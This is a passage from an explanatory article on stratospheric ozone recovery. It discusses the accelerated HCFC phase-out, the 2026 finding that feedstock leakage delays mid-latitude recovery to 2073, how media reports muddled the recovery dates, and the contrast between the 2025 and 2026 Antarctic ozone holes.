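In 2007 the members decided the schedule was too slow, without a new disaster to push them. They brought both deadlines forward by ten years, apart from a small allowance for servicing existing equipment. The 2010 international assessment estimated that this would avoid emissions equal to 600,000 to 800,000 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2011 and 2050, and return EESC to its 1980 level four or five years sooner.

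The saving looks smaller against the latest recovery dates. The 2010 assessment gave 2046 as the date of ozone recovery in the middle latitudes, and the estimate is now 2066. HCFC-22 stays in the air for about 12 years on average, so about 60% of a tonne released in 2040 would remain in 2046 but only about 11% in 2066. Each tonne also warms the planet as much as 1,960 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, so a faster HCFC phase-out today would do more for the climate than for the date of ozone recovery.

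### Chemicals used to make other chemicals

The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances used as feedstocks, the raw materials that factories use up in making something else. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, was the feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12. In principle the exemption makes sense, because a molecule that a factory turns into plastic never reaches the stratosphere.

In the 1990s the treaty's technical experts estimated that well-run plants leaked about 0.5% of what they produced, and they expected feedstock use to decline once CFC production ended. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that both were wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the chemical usually leaks: 2.5 percentage points during production, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6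 when the next factory converts it.

Atmospheric measurements gave the first evidence for the higher figure. Carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, when the treaty's members had banned all the uses that release it. A leak rate of 0.5%, plus known by-products and old waste sites, couldn't account for that much. Researchers then compared emissions of other feedstocks with the production countries reported and got leak rates of 2 to 4%. A separate calculation, based on estimated losses at each stage, gave the 3.6%. For carbon tetrachloride itself, researchers use 4.3%.

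Demand for feedstocks is growing partly because of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which countries are cutting their use of HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many air conditioners. The main substitutes are HFOs, which break down within days or weeks, and factories need carbon tetrachloride to make some of them. Another feedstock, HCFC-142b, is used to make a plastic for electric car batteries.

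Reimann and colleagues projected emissions to 2100 in three scenarios that differ only in how much feedstock leaks from 2024 on. Emissions are in thousands of tonnes, weighted by their effect on ozone compared with CFC-11.

| Leakage | Emissions in 2024 | Emissions in 2050 | EESC back to its 1980 level, middle latitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 15 | 2065 |
| 0.5% | 90 | 30 | 2066 |
| 3.6% (4.3% for carbon tetrachloride) | 90 | 63 | 2073 |

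If the 1990s estimate of the leak rate had been right, the exemption would have delayed ozone recovery by one year. At the actual rate, it adds seven more years of delay, with a range of 6 to 11. The leaks also add 0.028 watts per square metre of radiative forcing by 2100, about a quarter of the peak reduction from the modelled 1970s ban.

The projection depends on how fast the chemical industry grows. Reimann and colleagues cautiously assume that production of carbon tetrachloride increases by 4% a year until 2034 and then stops growing. If production of every feedstock kept growing at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well above ten years. Halon 1301 could add four more years if 26% of it leaks, as one estimate suggests.

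It is also too late to save the full seven years, because the comparison scenario cuts leaks to 0.5% overnight in 2024, and no government did that. Some of the remaining uncertainty is unrelated to feedstocks. All three scenarios include about 21,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride emissions from old sites and unexplained sources in 2022, and assume that these shrink by 5% a year to about 5,000 tonnes in 2050. If they didn't shrink at all, emissions in 2050 would be about 18,000 tonnes higher in CFC-11 terms. Sealing factories better wouldn't prevent this increase, which is about half the gap between the second and third rows of the table.

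Governments could have limited feedstock emissions as early as 1990, but the London Amendment only urged countries to minimise them. IISD reported that the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, and the Ozone Secretariat did not list feedstocks among the main outcomes of the 2026 meeting.

### When the ozone layer should recover

Ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in 2066, and so should EESC over the middle latitudes. Reimann and colleagues moved the second date to 2073. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), an Indian magazine's report on the feedstock study, compared 2073 with the Antarctic date, so a reader could easily conclude that the Antarctic ozone hole will last seven years longer. MIT, where one of the team works, blurred the same distinction by writing that "the ozone" returns to its 1980 state in 2066.

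| What returns to its 1980 level | 2022 assessment | With feedstock leaks at today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone, most of the world | about 2040 | not calculated |
| Ozone, Arctic | about 2045 | not calculated |
| Ozone, Antarctic | about 2066 | not calculated |
| EESC, middle latitudes | about 2066 | 2073 |

Feedstock leaks would probably delay the 2040 date by less than seven years, because the extra gas will have had only about 15 years to build up by then. They could delay the Antarctic date by more than the 2040 one, because the hole depends directly on chlorine and lasts into the decades when the leaks have the most effect.

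The 2022 dates also assume that countries keep to current policies. NOAA has published the Executive Summary of the 2026 assessment, and any recovery dates in it replace the ones above. In November 2026, NOAA and NASA scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century.

### A small hole, then a large one

The last two ozone holes look like evidence for opposite conclusions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
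|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Rank | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |
| Polar vortex | Weaker than normal in August | Unusually strong and large |

At the recent pace, chlorine over Antarctica fell by less than 1% between the two.

The weather changed a great deal from 2025 to 2026. Large waves in the lower atmosphere normally travel up into the stratosphere, where they disturb the polar vortex and warm the air inside it, but they were especially weak in August and September 2026. The vortex's strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole than usual, NOAA reported, so a larger area was cold enough to form the clouds that free chlorine. The year before, a weak vortex had kept temperatures above average, meteorologist Laura Ciasto told SciTechDaily.

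A change in the weather made the two holes differ by 6.3 million square kilometres, nearly twice the roughly 3.5 million that falling chlorine had taken off the 2026 hole since 2000.

We can use these figures to ask how long it would take to see the recovery in the area of the hole alone. Falling chlorine has been shrinking the hole by about 0.14 million square kilometres a year. Suppose weather pushes the area up or down by about 3 million in a typical year, roughly half the difference between the last two holes. The uncertainty in a trend fitted to *n* years of data is then about

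3 × √(12 / *n*³) million square kilometres a year

The trend is twice as large as this uncertainty only after about 28 years, which is longer than the time since chlorine peaked. A run of years with unusually low ozone, such as 2020 to 2022 in the Antarctic, can hide the trend for even longer. Changes in how air moves ozone around can also mask the recovery in other parts of the world, according to WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 3* (2025), and strong solar activity helped to raise ozone levels in 2024.

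Measures of the hole other than area help a little. The ozone mass deficit is the weight of ozone that would have to be added to reach 220 Dobson units throughout the hole, so it reflects depth as well as area. In 2025 it peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 4* (2026). The 2026 hole was wide but not especially deep. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, and NOAA describes the loss as less severe than in the record years 10 or 20 years ago. That fits with less chlorine spread over a larger cold area.

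Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, sees the ozone hole's later start in recent years as a sign of healing, because less chlorine takes longer to destroy the same amount of ozone. But the start date also varies with the weather. In 2025, ozone loss began relatively early, in late August, even though that year's hole was one of the smallest in decades.
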